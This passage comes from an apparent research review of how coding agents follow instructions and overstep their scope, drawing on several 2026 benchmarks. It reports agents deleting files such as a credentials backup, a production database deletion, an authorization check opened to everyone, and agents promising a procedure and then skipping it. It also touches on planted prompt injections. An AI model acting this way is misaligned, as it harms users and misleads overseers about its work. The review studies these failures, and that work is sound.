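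The researchers suggest that the weaker models lacked relevant training data, but a comparison of released models can't establish this or isolate the effect of agentic tuning. Kimi K2.6 and Opus 4.8 come from different companies, which made different choices at every stage of training, and some of the other models ran in different harnesses. A low score could come from too little agentic tuning as easily as from too much. To isolate the effect of tuning, researchers would have to test one model before and after it, on the same tasks and in the same harness. The Amazon team came close by measuring its model after each training stage, but its instruction tests used single replies rather than agentic tasks. Within the GPT-5.4 family, scores for finishing tasks and for following instructions both rise with model size, so models that are better at finishing tasks are not always worse at following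 instructions.

*The Compliance Gap* (Shin, 2026) reports that the best success rate on AgentIF, a 2025 benchmark built on long system prompts with many constraints, was below 30% that year. The best models now score in the high 80s on the skills study, but this doesn't show a threefold improvement, because the skills study gives partial credit. An agent that satisfies each of ten requirements with an independent probability of 0.88 satisfies all ten in only 0.88¹⁰ ≈ 28% of cases. A score in the high 80s could therefore still mean that the agent breaks at least one instruction in most tasks with long lists of instructions.

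### When the plan clashes with the model's habits

An agent's instructions sometimes differ from how it learned to work. To study this, Liu and colleagues examined 21,120 trajectories from SWE-agent, an open harness for repairing software, running GPT-5 mini, DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-R1 or Devstral-small. Across eight settings, the agent received the standard plan, no plan, a plan with a step removed (two versions), a plan with a step added (two versions), a plan with two steps swapped, or the standard plan repeated every five steps.

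Without a plan, Devstral-small still worked through most of the standard steps, and GPT-5 mini did much the same but often skipped the reproduction test. The two DeepSeek models mostly read the code and patched it. The researchers think the models learned these workflows in training.

The swapped plan is the clearest test of whether an instruction can override such a habit. In this plan, the agent had to patch the code first and write the reproduction test afterwards. Devstral-small often wrote the test first anyway. Its score for order was 0.75 on the problems it solved and 0.71 on the others, compared with 0.99 and 0.97 when it received the standard plan with reminders. DeepSeek-V3 often went straight to the patch, as the new plan required, but this is weak evidence that it was obeying because it tends to skip the reproduction test regardless of the plan.

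The same doubt applies to good scores on the standard plan. Devstral-small, the coding specialist of the four models, followed the standard order very closely. On that test alone, it would look excellent at following instructions, but its behaviour under the swapped plan suggests that much of this was habit rather than a response to the plan it was given.

Removing a step from the plan is a less convincing way to check whether agents obey, because leaving a step out doesn't forbid it. When the plan left out the reproduction test, Devstral-small and GPT-5 mini often wrote one anyway, and their scores fell, but writing a test is well within the scope of a request to fix a bug.

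The effect of adding a step depended on where it was added. One version told agents to run the existing tests before reading any code and again at the end. Devstral-small and GPT-5 mini already ran existing tests unprompted and did almost as well as before. DeepSeek-V3 took fewer than 60% of the planned steps and solved fewer problems, possibly because the long test output distracted it from the fault. Asking for a summary at the end changed little for these three models. DeepSeek-R1 is hard to judge in several of these settings because it wrote its tool calls in the wrong format in hundreds of runs.

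Following the plan usually helped. All four models solved fewer problems without it, and the DeepSeek models lost the most even though they had followed it least. However, each model also solved some problems only without the plan. Typically, the plan told the model to reproduce the fault, the model wrote a faulty test, and it then kept revising its patch to satisfy that test. Some of these differences were due to chance, but 4 to 16 cases per model remained after the researchers excluded problems whose outcome varied between identical runs. In those cases, an agent that ignored the instruction would have been more likely to pass, which is the situation the reward argument depends on.

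These results are a better measure of how strongly an instruction influences an agent's work than of how often agents break constraints. The plan in SWE-agent's prompt is advice about method, and Liu and colleagues don't think agents should follow it as strictly as possible. GPT-5 mini, for example, tended to skip the reproduction test on easy problems and write one on hard problems, which is arguably good judgment. Skipping the test on a one-line fix is not comparable to editing a file the user said to leave alone.

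### Rules in instruction files

Instruction files contain firmer rules. One study tested a single artificial rule under controlled conditions, and another surveyed thousands of real rules.

*Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files* reports a controlled experiment in which a rule told Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to begin every new or modified function with the comment "// @tracked". The comment is easy to add and easy to detect. Without the rule, it appeared in none of 1,669 functions, so any compliance must come from the instruction. This makes the experiment a cleaner measurement than the skills study, where agents scored well on instructions they had never read.

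The experiment ran 1,650 sessions, mostly with Claude Sonnet 4.6, to test common beliefs about how to write instruction files. It varied the file's length from 25 to 500 lines, moved the rule from the top to the bottom, spread the instructions over more files, and added a contradictory rule in a second file that said not to place such comments inside functions.

| What varied | Share of functions with the comment |
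|---|---|
| Length of the file | 60.0% to 67.7% |
| Position of the rule | 61.8% to 67.7% |
| Number of files | 61.7% to 68.2% |
| Contradictory rule absent or present | 63.7% or 64.1% |

None of these differences was statistically detectable. The evidence for no effect is fairly strong for length and contradiction, but position and number of files could still make a difference of up to about six points. The result does not support the common advice to keep these files under 300 lines, although results might differ for a file of several thousand lines.

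More worryingly, roughly a third of the functions lacked the comment under almost every arrangement, even though the rule was very simple. Compliance depended much more on the task than on the file. It was 71.3% when the agent built a new analytics page and 45.1% when it reworked an existing sidebar. The sidebar task was the only one that mainly involved changing existing code, so the experiment can't establish whether that caused the lower compliance.

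Compliance also tended to fall during a session. Each additional function lowered the odds of compliance by 5.6% on average, so an agent that starts at 75% compliance would fall to about 63% after ten more functions. However, one of the three longer tasks showed no overall decline. On the analytics page, compliance in component files (the reusable parts of a page) fell from 98% among the first three functions to 14% after the fifteenth, but it stayed high in the files that define whole pages and layouts. This pattern emerged only during the analysis and still needs independent replication.

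Voria and colleagues looked at what happens in real projects. They matched 621 versions of instruction files with 6,541 commits, or saved sets of changes, made by GitHub Copilot, Claude Code and OpenAI Codex. A language model wrote a small checking program for each instruction. The researchers accepted a program only if it gave the right answer on test examples and at least one independently written program agreed with it. In the end they could check 2,053 instructions against at least one relevant commit:

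- Agents followed 54.4% of the instructions in every relevant commit.
- They followed 37.3% in none.
- They followed only 8.3% some of the time.

Agents complied in 59.8% of relevant commits on average, but very few instructions had compliance rates close to that average. A developer would therefore learn little from it about how often agents follow a particular rule.

Small samples make the division look slightly sharper than it is, because about a quarter of the instructions had only one relevant commit and could score only 0% or 100%. But they don't fully explain it, since 86% of instructions with at least five commits were still at one extreme or the other.

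Errors in the checking programs are a bigger problem. When one of the researchers inspected 94 accepted programs, 29% did not implement their instructions correctly. The most common mistake was to treat an example as a requirement, such as accepting only the filename that the instruction gave as an illustration. A program with this mistake would fail the agent every time, so such mistakes could account for much of the 37% of instructions that agents supposedly never followed. Other errors favour the agents, since many programs count an instruction as followed unless they find a violation. The programs also check whole files rather than just the changed lines, so an agent can get credit or blame for code that was already there.

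The survey has no baseline either, so an instruction that agents always follow may describe what they would have done without it, as the skills study found for many instructions. Copilot complied at a mean rate of 66% and Claude Code at 52%, but this comparison is equally uncertain because they were working from different instruction files in different projects.

The two studies don't contradict each other. The experiment found partial compliance and the survey found mostly all-or-nothing compliance, but the experiment counted functions while the survey counted commits. If two thirds of the functions in a commit have the required comment, that is a partial success when counting functions but would probably be a failure when counting commits.

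### Promising a procedure and doing something else

An agent can also agree to follow a procedure and then not follow it. Shin compared what agents promised with the logs of their tool calls. In the main experiment, six models had 50 files to check. The procedure was to read them one at a time, but the models could also use a batch tool that handled many at once. The compliance gap is the share of sessions in which an agent agrees to the procedure minus the share in which it carries it out. Claude Sonnet 4 had the largest possible gap, 100 percentage points, because it agreed in all ten sessions and used the batch tool in all ten. Under the default prompt, none of the six models read the files individually in any of its ten sessions.

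This looks like total disobedience, but it may not be. The study summarizes the default prompt as "check these files", which doesn't rule out reading them in a batch. If the prompt contained nothing more explicit, the shortcut broke no rule, although the promise was still false. A different prompt explicitly told the models not to read in batches, and this is closer to a real constraint:

| Model | Compliance when told not to read in batches |
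|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 93% |
| Mistral Small 24B | 90% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 10% |
| GPT-4o | 0% |

A clear prohibition worked well for four of the six models. These models are now old, and the results may not carry over to current ones, but they suggest that some apparent disobedience comes from vague rules.

Compliance also varied with the procedure. Models recorded a reason for each decision in 97% of sessions, but masked personal data before analysing a file in only 4%. The masking task had no batch tool, so the temptation of a shortcut tool can't fully explain why models skip procedures. Shin argues that training rewards the text people see. Recorded reasons improve that text, but readers can't tell from it what order the model did the steps in. This explanation fits the results, but no experiment tested it by varying the reward.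 It also fits chat training better than the agentic training at Poolside or Amazon, which rewards results that a program checks.

The study proves that if the reward depends only on text, two models can earn the same reward while behaving differently. This doesn't establish the study's claim that the gap is inevitable under such a reward, because a model could still earn the full reward and keep its promises. Some further assumption would have to explain why training doesn't find that model.

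Nine people read the text from 29 pairs of sessions without seeing the logs. By majority vote, they recognized none of the 15 sessions in which the agent had followed the procedure. They may have been reluctant to believe any agent, and they agreed little with each other. Even so, the developer who asked for the login fix would do better to check the changes and the log than to trust a final message saying that the public interface is intact.

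### Ignored rules and lost rules

An agent can break a stated rule in two ways that can look identical from outside. The rule may still be in the agent's context, the text that the model can read at that step, while something else determines what the model does. Or the rule may no longer be in the context. A long task can produce more text than the model can take in, so many harnesses replace older messages with a summary. If the summary leaves out a rule, the model can't follow it, however obedient it is.

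In February 2026, an agent running on OpenClaw, an open-source agent system, apparently lost a user's instruction while working on their email inbox. The user had told it to wait for approval before acting, and the rule seems to have dropped out when the system compressed the context. Reading the compressed text would show whether it did. If the rule was still there, the model ignored it. Otherwise, the harness was at fault, and the incident is little evidence of whether the model respects limits.

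Between these two cases, the rule may remain in the context but lose influence as other text accumulates. The best evidence for this is the effect of reminders in *From Plan to Action*. Repeating the plan every five steps raised the number of problems solved for all four models, and Liu and colleagues observed fewer detours into irrelevant directories. However, the reminders improved compliance only for DeepSeek-V3. Reminders may also work by adding emphasis rather than by restoring something the model had lost track of. The same ambiguity affects Shin's finding that models followed the procedure in 30 out of 30 cases after a single correction during the session.

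An instruction's fading influence can't explain every violation. Habit better explains why Devstral-small, under the swapped plan, wrote its reproduction test too early. It did so near the start of the task, when little text separated the instruction from the action. In the "// @tracked" experiment, compliance collapsed in one kind of file but stayed high in another, late in the same sessions. An agent that had lost the rule altogether would be expected to leave the comment out everywhere.

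Asking the agent to repeat the rule after a violation would distinguish some of these cases. If it can't, the rule is probably no longer in its context. If it can, the rule was available but may have had little influence until the question drew attention to it. If the agent in the inbox had lost the rule, more training in obedience wouldn't have helped, but a harness that copied the rule word for word each time it compressed the context might have. For Devstral-small's habit, training is more likely to help than preserving the rule in context.

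## Doing more than was asked

The agent that deleted the old credentials file broke no stated rule, so whether the deletion was a fault depends on what the request authorized. Three benchmarks from 2026 are designed to judge agents' actions this way, and two of them report that agents overstep in about one run in five. Those figures depend heavily on how the researchers chose the tasks and what they counted as overstepping.

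### What counts as an overeager action

Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Overeager Coding Agents*, give a formal definition. If *A* is the set of actions that a prompt authorizes, explicitly or implicitly, then an action *op* is overeager when

$$op \notin A \quad \text{and} \quad \left( \Delta\Sigma^{\text{write}}_{op} \neq \emptyset \ \text{ or } \ \Delta\Sigma^{\text{read}}_{op} \cap R_{\text{sensitive}} \neq \emptyset \right)$$

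In words, the action is unauthorized, and it either changes the environment Σ or reads from one of a listed set of sensitive places, such as SSH keys or the user's command history. Opening an ordinary file doesn't count, and neither does a deletion that the agent considers but never carries out. Nearly all the difficulty is in determining *A*, because the definition includes no method for working out what a prompt implicitly authorizes. In practice the researchers decide this in advance for each scenario.

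An overeager action differs from a broken constraint because no instruction forbade it. If the developer had written "delete nothing", deleting the credentials file would have broken a constraint. A capability error is a failed attempt at something the request authorized, such as a fix to the login code that accidentally locks everyone out. In a third-party attack, someone plants instructions for the agent in a file or web page. The agent might delete the same file, but it would be following those instructions rather than its own reading of the request.

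These categories partly overlap in the benchmarks. About a third of the scenarios in Qu and colleagues' main set state explicitly what is out of scope, so an agent that goes beyond that scope has broken a constraint. One of their 24 types of overreach is obeying an instruction planted in a file, although they describe such attacks as a separate subject.

It can also be hard to distinguish overreach from a capability error. In one of Qu and colleagues' scenarios, the user wanted a failing test of an admin page to pass. Claude Code changed the authorization check to let everyone through, leaving only a comment where the real check should be. Qu and colleagues call this a strategic choice, not a lack of ability. But by the agent's account, the original check rejected everyone, so it needed repair, and the agent may simply have repaired it badly.

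### When an unrequested step belongs to the task

An unrequested step is implied if the agent can't properly do the task without it, or if the user or the project has made clear that this kind of work normally includes it. *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026) makes a similar distinction when it instructs a judge to sort each action into categories that include the requested work, "necessary-collateral" changes, expansions of scope and destructive shortcuts.

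Adding a missing import is usually an easy case. If the repaired login code calls a function from another module, it won't run until the file imports that module, so the request to fix the test covers the import. It's harder if the module belongs to a package that the project doesn't yet use. Installing the package might affect everyone who works on the project, and the agent could perhaps have fixed the test without it. If the agent notices a missing import in an unrelated file, the request doesn't cover it, and mentioning it in the final message is enough.

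Reformatting the file is different because the login test passes without it. The change may be harmless and easy to undo, but it can hide a three-line fix among hundreds of altered lines, which makes the developer's review harder. Reformatting would be in scope if the project's instruction file told agents to run a formatter on every file they edit. Whether it is overeager therefore depends on the project's instructions as well as the user's request.

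Deleting an apparently stale backup is the most dangerous of these cases, because the agent often judges it stale from little more than its filename. Qu and colleagues give agents a casual request to tidy a directory containing two trash files, two project files, and .env.old, which holds the only copy of the production credentials. In their illustration, three of four agents deleted .env.old. A request to tidy up does authorize some deletions, so this is less clearly overreach than deleting the file during a login fix. However, leaving the file in place does the user almost no harm, while deleting it may be irreversible, so the agent should need much stronger evidence that the user wants it gone.

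Telling the user about an extra change doesn't bring it within scope, but it makes the fault less serious. *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* instructs its judge to give credit when the agent clearly discloses an expansion and provides a way to reverse it, though only if the action is reversible. The judge is also told to accept changes that the agent proposes but doesn't make, and to mark the agent down for leaving extra changes undisclosed or making many independent ones. Penalizing many changes seems right, since one small cleanup may be welcome but twenty would amount to a different project.

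### How OverEager-Gen builds and scores its scenarios

Qu and colleagues published their benchmark, OverEager-Gen, in May 2026. They started with 101 expert-designed scenarios covering 24 types of overreach, such as collecting credentials, disabling safety checks and changing unrelated settings. Each type had to match at least three outside sources, such as security standards or reported incidents. A program then made five variants of each scenario by changing the prompt style, the directory complexity, the number of distractions, how explicitly the text marks what is out of scope, and the choice of traps, which are fixed rules that fire when the agent takes a particular unauthorized step.

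The next stage checked that each scenario could distinguish a careful agent from a careless one. For this the researchers used three scripted behaviours: cautious, moderate and overeager. If *T* is the set of traps that a script triggers, a scenario passes only when

$$T_{\text{cautious}} \subseteq T_{\text{moderate}} \subseteq T_{\text{overeager}} \quad \text{and} \quad T_{\text{cautious}} \neq T_{\text{overeager}}$$

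For example, in one cleanup scenario the cautious script deletes only temporary files and triggers no traps. The moderate script also deletes an old database file, which triggers one trap. The overeager script deletes two directories and triggers two traps.

The check is a sensible idea, but it had no effect on the final selection. The pipeline rejected only five of the 505 candidates, and all five were duplicates. A scenario that passes the check may also fail to catch a real agent, and several of the 24 types never caught one.

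Two channels record what the agent does during each run. In the first, small wrapper programs stand in for commands such as rm, git and curl, and log every call before passing it on. The second records the harness's own event stream, because an agent can also read or edit files with the harness's built-in tools, which never go through the shell. The researchers also compare the files before and after the run. A fixed program then applies the traps to this record and labels the run overeager if at least one fires. It decides separately whether the agent completed the task.

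Two people reviewed 50 of these verdicts. The rules had flagged 25 runs, and the reviewers' majority vote agreed on 19 of them and added none. This suggests that the rules sometimes raise false alarms. It is weaker evidence that they rarely miss anything, because the reviewers had little chance of noticing a missed action. They saw the rules' verdict, the traps that had fired and only the first 200 characters of the prompt.

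Most of the false alarms came from scenarios about race conditions, where a trap could fire because the file it was meant to inspect was missing. In a repeat of the benchmark, these scenarios accounted for about 11 of the 62 flagged runs for Claude Code with the model GLM-4.6. If most of those 11 were false alarms, the true rate would be closer to 10% than to the reported 12.4%.

### What changes when the prompt states the scope

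Before the main benchmark, Qu and colleagues ran an experiment with 76 scenarios in Claude Code. Each scenario had two prompts, identical except that one stated what the user consented to. The table shows how often the agent overstepped.

| Model running in Claude Code | Scope stated | Statement removed |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.6 | 0.0% | 17.1% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 3.9% | 21.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.9% | 15.8% |

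The agent running GLM-4.6 overstepped in 13 of the 76 scenarios when the prompt didn't state the scope and in none when it did. If stating the scope made no difference, each of those 13 changes would have been equally likely to go in either direction, and the chance of all 13 going the same way would be 2 × (1/2)¹³, or about 0.0002.

Qu and colleagues conclude that stating the scope changes what a benchmark measures. An agent that has a list of permitted actions can check each step against the list instead of inferring what the user would want. Such a test measures compliance with explicit limits, and an agent could score perfectly on it but still overstep when the limits are unwritten. This is a good reason not to compare overeager rates between benchmarks that state the scope and benchmarks that don't. The result is encouraging for users, because a short statement of scope prevented most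 of the overreach in these 76 scenarios.

The size of the effect is much less certain. In the main set of 500 scenarios, Claude Code with GLM-4.6 overstepped in 14.4% of those with no marked boundary and 11.8% of those with an explicit one. That 2.6-point difference could easily be chance, as could the 3.1-point difference for MiniMax-M2.7. Qu and colleagues attribute the smaller effect to the other features that vary in the main set. But random variation in those features wouldn't shrink the average effect unless the statement matters only in some combinations. It seems more likely that the 76 scenarios were unusually sensitive to the wording, and the researchers treat the larger figures as an upper bound. Results on the small set were also unstable. MiniMax-M2.7's rate without the statement was 21.1% in one run and 6.6% in another.

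### How much depends on the harness

The main benchmark tested 15 combinations of harness and model on 500 scenarios each, for about 7,500 runs. Three of the models ran in all four harnesses:

| Harness | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | MiniMax-M2.7 | GLM-4.6 | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 27.7% | 11.8% | 12.8% | 69.9% |
| Codex CLI | 5.4% | 6.6% | 13.5% | 73.5% |
| Gemini CLI | 10.4% | 10.0% | 13.1% | 71.6% |
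| OpenHands | 1.1% | 0.2% | 4.5% | 74.8% |

Qu and colleagues describe the first three harnesses as permissive and OpenHands as one that asks before continuing. The permissive harnesses had overeager rates of 5.4% to 27.7%, compared with 0.2% to 4.5% for OpenHands. Sonnet 4.6 alone ranged from 1.1% to 27.7% depending on the harness. The rate also depended on the model. In Claude Code, Sonnet 4.6 and MiniMax-M2.7 differed by 15.9 points. OpenHands completed slightly more tasks than the other harnesses, so asking first didn't prevent it from finishing the work in this test.

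The result for Sonnet 4.6 in Claude Code needs checking, because the paper's figures for it are inconsistent. The paper reports 14 triggers of the most serious traps in total, but its figures also imply that about 44 of 500 runs (8.8%) triggered at least one. Both the 27.7% and the 15.9-point gap depend on this result. Without it, the permissive harnesses would range from 5.4% to 13.5% on the shared models, and the largest gap between models in one harness would be 8.1 points. OpenHands would still have the lowest rates.

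It is also unclear whether asking explains OpenHands's low rates. The researchers turned off confirmation prompts in the harnesses and didn't compare OpenHands with a version that never asks. The difference could come from its system prompt or another part of how it runs the model. This comparison also can't settle the separate question of how to design a permission system.

A second benchmark from an overlapping team reversed the ranking. Qu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SNARE*, tested the same four harnesses, and Sonnet 4.6 was again one of the models:

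| Harness running Claude Sonnet 4.6 | OverEager-Gen | SNARE |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 27.7% | 19.6% |
| Codex CLI | 5.4% | 11.2% |
| Gemini CLI | 10.4% | 11.0% |
| OpenHands | 1.1% | 42.8% |

OpenHands had the lowest rate in one study and the highest, by a wide margin, in the other, although the two studies used nearly the same version of its software. Both found that the harness matters more than the model, but a different harness was safest in each, so a developer can't use this evidence to choose one.

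### Why SNARE's rates are not rates in ordinary use

SNARE looks for situations in which agents overstep. It combines 24 types of overreach with five consent conditions (silence, explicit or implied permission, and explicit or implied refusal), giving 120 categories. Each of 20 harness and model combinations made 500 runs on scenarios from a pool of 1,000. The agents overstepped in 19.51% of the 10,000 runs, with rates ranging from 4.8% to 57.2% across combinations.

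The method, Thompson sampling, directs more runs to categories that have already produced overreach. For each category it keeps a probability distribution over the unknown rate of overreach, starting with Beta(1, 1), which treats all rates as equally likely. Each run adds one to the first number if it triggers a trap and one to the second if it doesn't. A category with three triggers in four runs therefore has Beta(4, 2), with a mean of 0.67, while a category with none in four has Beta(1, 5), with a mean of 0.17. Before each round, the program draws a random value from every distribution and favours the categories with the highest draws. It also guarantees each type of overreach at least 15 runs, so the search doesn't concentrate on a few types.

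SNARE then adds pressure to each scenario, such as a claim that a demo starts in five minutes, a label marking the request as forwarded from an executive, or a tempting file like a command history containing an access key. One addition, "Feel free to clean up anything else", arguably permits the agent to make the deletions that the benchmark may count as overeager.

Qu and colleagues acknowledge that their figures are elicitation rates and not estimates of how often agents overstep in normal work. An invented example shows how far apart the two can be. Suppose 5% of ordinary requests contain a strong temptation, and an agent oversteps in 40% of those but only 1% of the rest. Its rate in ordinary use is

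$$0.05 \times 0.40 + 0.95 \times 0.01 \approx 3\%$$

If half of a benchmark's scenarios contain the temptation, the same agent scores 20.5%. To convert one rate into the other, we would need to know how common such temptations are in real work, which SNARE doesn't measure. OverEager-Gen doesn't measure it either, because all its scenarios contain a trap. Real incidents show that the problem also occurs outside benchmarks. In July 2025, for example, an agent from the company Replit deleted a production database, although according to Qu and colleagues' source this happened during a code freeze, so the agent had probably broken a constraint as well.

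SNARE's definition of overeager behavior probably matters even more than how it chooses scenarios. It flags a run if a trap fires or if the agent leaves any file added or deleted. Read literally, this would flag an agent for creating a migration script that the user had requested. Qu and colleagues concede that the rule also catches changes the user would have accepted. In the 16 combinations with enough data to plot, traps fired in an average of only 1.6% to 6.5% of runs during sampling. The file rule therefore seems to account for most of the 19.51%, and it could also explain OpenHands's reversal if that harness tends to leave extra files behind. The adaptive search contributed little, since later rounds triggered no more traps than earlier ones.

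In 11 of the 26 scenarios where different agents were most reliably judged to overstep, the user had given explicit or implied permission, according to the benchmark's own labels. That permission may not have covered the step that triggered the verdict, but unless we know that it didn't, we can't assume the agents in those scenarios did anything unauthorized.

### Overstepping outside software development

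*Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li and colleagues at Northeastern, Carnegie Mellon and UNC-Chapel Hill, October 2026) extends the question to ten kinds of work, including travel, finance and healthcare. Its benchmark, AuthorizationBench, starts from 44 documented cases in which an agent exceeded its authority. For each case, the researchers write a contract with the user's instruction, the criteria for completing the task, and the specific actions that the source case treated as unauthorized. In one task, the user asks an agent to find the cause of a programming error and lets it consult a forum. The agent oversteps if it posts a reply from the user's account, even if it also finds the right fix.

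The team expanded the 44 cases to 286 tasks by changing the setting, the stakes or the source of pressure on the agent. The agent can complete every task without overstepping, but nothing technically prevents it from overstepping. A simulated user answers only when the agent contacts them, and refuses any unauthorized step the agent proposes. Four models ran at low and high reasoning effort in three harnesses, which gives 286 × 4 × 2 × 3 = 6,864 runs.

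Agents overstepped in 19.2% of these runs. GPT-5.6 Sol had the lowest rate of any combination of model, harness and effort, 10.5%, but its rate was 19.9% in a different harness at lower effort. The highest rate was 26.6%, for GLM 5.3. More reasoning made almost no difference overall (19.1% against 19.3%), but its effect varied by model. GPT-5.6 Sol's rate fell from 17.0% to 13.9%, while Claude Sonnet 5's rose from 16.2% to 19.6%.

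Zhang and colleagues used Claude Opus 5.5 as a judge, and a person who didn't know its verdicts agreed with it on 97 of 100 runs. One of the disagreements shows that it can be unclear what a user has authorized. The user had asked the AI agent to send some performance dates to a booking agent, and the AI also included the venue, city and ticket tier. The person considered these details unauthorized, but the judge treated them as context.

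The 19.2% covers more than overeager actions. In 118 of the 286 tasks, the pressure comes from malicious text that a third party planted. Other tasks contain a phrase with two plausible readings, so the agent may have guessed wrong about an unclear request. Still, leaving out the attacks probably wouldn't lower the rate. Among 87 pairs of tasks that differed in the source of pressure, agents overstepped more often under ordinary pressure (23.5%) than under attack (17.6%). Developers may have trained these models to resist planted instructions, but the study doesn't test this.

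Zhang and colleagues' data don't support their claim that a user who delegates five tasks can expect the agent to overstep in one, because they built the tasks from known failures and put pressure on the agent in every one. The figure almost matches SNARE's by coincidence, since the two benchmarks count different things on different tasks. The true rate on these tasks could also be higher, because the judge checks only for the unauthorized actions named in each contract.

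### When users want the extra help

One objection to all three benchmarks is that users often welcome unrequested work, as Jenil Shah did when Claude Opus 4 added input validation to his plugin. *Instructions Are Evidence, Not Objectives* also says that an agent can infer useful requirements from the project, and an agent that did only what the request spelled out would miss them.

Zhang and colleagues would reply that overstepping is a fault even if it turns out well. They borrow this view from the law of agency, which requires someone acting for another person to stay within the authority they were given. In their opening example, a user asks which emails she could archive or delete, and the agent archives and deletes some itself. The messages are unimportant, but she wanted to make the decision. This argument is convincing for an inbox, but less so for input validation that an agent adds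 to new code, because the user can review and reject the change before it takes effect.

The value of an extra step also depends on what happens if the agent is wrong. Suppose it saves the user *b* minutes if welcome and costs *c* minutes if not, and *p* is the probability that it is welcome. On average, the step is worth taking when

$$pb > (1-p)c, \quad \text{that is,} \quad p > \frac{c}{b+c}$$

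If input validation saves ten minutes when wanted and takes five to remove when unwanted, the agent needs to be a little over 33% confident that the user wants it. If deleting a backup saves one minute but a mistake loses eight hours of work, the agent needs to be about 99.8% confident. These numbers are invented, and the calculation ignores the user's interest in making the decision, but they show why an agent could reasonably add code freely and almost never delete files, a distinction that a single overeager rate does not capture.

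None of the three benchmarks measures the benefit of initiative alongside its harm. They record whether the agent completed the requested task but give no credit for useful additions, so an agent that finished its tasks and never did anything extra would look ideal. To measure both, researchers could ask the people who made the requests to rate each unrequested step, including how much of their time it saved or wasted.

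The completion figures are some evidence against a simple trade-off between finishing tasks and staying within scope. Across Zhang and colleagues' 24 combinations, completion and overstepping had a correlation of zero. But most combinations completed between 93% and 97% of the tasks, and a correlation is hard to detect when completion varies so little. Every task also had an authorized solution, so the result might differ for work that can only be finished by overstepping.

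Agents overstepped in 14.0% of runs where they consulted the simulated user before finishing, compared with 21.6% of the rest. This doesn't establish that asking prevented the overreach, since more careful agents might both ask more and overstep less, or some tasks might prompt more questions. In 68% of the overstepping runs where the agent asked something, it asked only afterwards, when it was too late for a refusal to help. The simulated user was also unusually easy to consult, because it had a fixed idea of what was allowed and didn't mind being interrupted. Zhang and colleagues call for studies with real people to find out how much autonomy they would give up for more control over the agent.

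## When an agent should ask, assume or stop

An agent can't resolve an unclear request simply by being more obedient. The developer with two failing login tests wrote "the failing login test", which could mean either one. The agent can ask which one the developer means, assume an answer and carry on, or stop. Any of these can be the wrong choice, since a question takes up the user's time and a wrong assumption takes time to repair.

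### A rule for interrupting

A simple rule is to ask when a wrong guess would cost more, on average, than the interruption. If *p* is the chance that the agent's best guess is wrong, *C* the cost of repairing the mistake, and *k* the cost of interrupting the user, the agent should ask when

$$pC > k$$

In an invented case, an agent has a 20% chance of being wrong, and asking a question takes ten minutes of the user's time. If a mistaken deletion would take five hours to repair, the expected repair time is 0.2 × 300 = 60 minutes, so the agent should ask. It should ask before this deletion whenever the chance of error is above 10/300, or about 3.3%. If the agent is renaming a variable and a wrong name would take three minutes to fix, the expected repair time is 0.2 × 3 = 0.6 minutes. The agent should go ahead, because even a certain mistake would take less time to fix than the question would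 take to answer.

The rule depends on the user's answer settling the matter. Suppose the user remembers what the file was for in only one case in ten. Asking then saves an average of 6 minutes of repairs but takes 10, so it isn't worth doing. But deleting the file still leads to an hour of repairs on average, so the agent should leave it alone and mention it. The rule compares only asking and acting, so it leaves out cases where the agent should skip the step.

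It also assumes that the agent's estimate of *p* is accurate. If the agent estimates a 2% chance of error when the true chance is 20%, it expects to lose only 6 minutes and deletes the file without asking. If it estimates 20% when the true chance is 1%, it asks, taking 10 minutes of the user's time to avoid an expected loss of 3 minutes.

More generally, *Proactive Service Agents* (2026) states that a question is worth the expected improvement in the agent's later decisions, minus the burden of asking. A question has no value as information if the answer would not change what the agent believes, what it is allowed to do, or which action is best. The needless question about editing the faulty line of login code is an example.

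Stating an assumption and proceeding is often a good compromise. *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (2026), a study of research agents, counts this separately from asking and from failing to notice that the request is unclear. Stating the assumption lowers *C* if the user reads it before much work depends on it, but it doesn't help if the agent has already deleted something. How much an interruption burdens the user also depends on the question. *iPrefBench* (2026) found that phone-operating agents word their questions well but sometimes leave out options that are visible on the screen, so the user has to look them up.

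Tests of such rules have had mixed results. In *Value of Information*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) had agents weigh the expected benefit of a question against the effort it demands of the user. This matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternatives across four domains, including medical diagnosis and flight booking. In *Ask Less, Ask Better* (2026), however, agents with a fixed budget of interruptions chose more valuable questions than agents using the paper's own version of the rule. That version asked whenever a question would sufficiently raise the probability of the most likely interpretation. It didn't consider how serious a mistake would be, so it would treat the deletion and the renaming alike.

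### How often agents guess

In *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026), Ji, Zhang and colleagues tested agents on requests to maintain software systems, such as deleting stale branches, rolling back releases or silencing alerts. They built 69 tasks from documented incidents, known vulnerabilities and the behaviour of real tools, and produced 32 versions of each request, 2,208 in all. The versions differ in how clearly they state the action, how precisely they identify what it applies to, and whether they place the work on a contained system or on a shared or production one. The environment and the correct action stay the same across all versions of a task.

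A program then checks for two kinds of violation. An agent acts on the wrong target if it changes an object other than the intended one, for example by deleting a colleague's branch. Its action is excessive if it does more than the task needs, such as deleting the right branch with a command that also removes others. Naming the branch in the request should help prevent wrong targets, but an agent can still take excessive action when it knows which branch the user means. However, the study's figures imply that 84% to 95% of runs with a wrong target also counted as excessive.

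| Harness and model | Correct action only | Crossed a boundary | Crossed a boundary, among runs that acted | Asked a question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCode, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 19.8% | 27.9% | 58% | 38.3% |
| OpenCode, Codex-5.1-mini | 25.3% | 32.2% | 56% | 10.5% |
| OpenCode, DeepSeek-v4 | 36.8% | 46.3% | 56% | 1.7% |
| Claude Code, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 21.4% | 27.0% | 56% | 44.5% |
| Codex, Codex-5.1-mini | 15.5% | 32.6% | 68% | 31.8% |

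The abstract reports that 55.8% to 67.8% of runs crossed at least one boundary, but this range covers only runs in which the agent acted. Among all runs, the share was 27.0% to 46.3%. DeepSeek-v4 had the most correct actions and the most violations because it acted in 83% of runs and hardly ever asked. Four of the five combinations went wrong about equally often when they acted.

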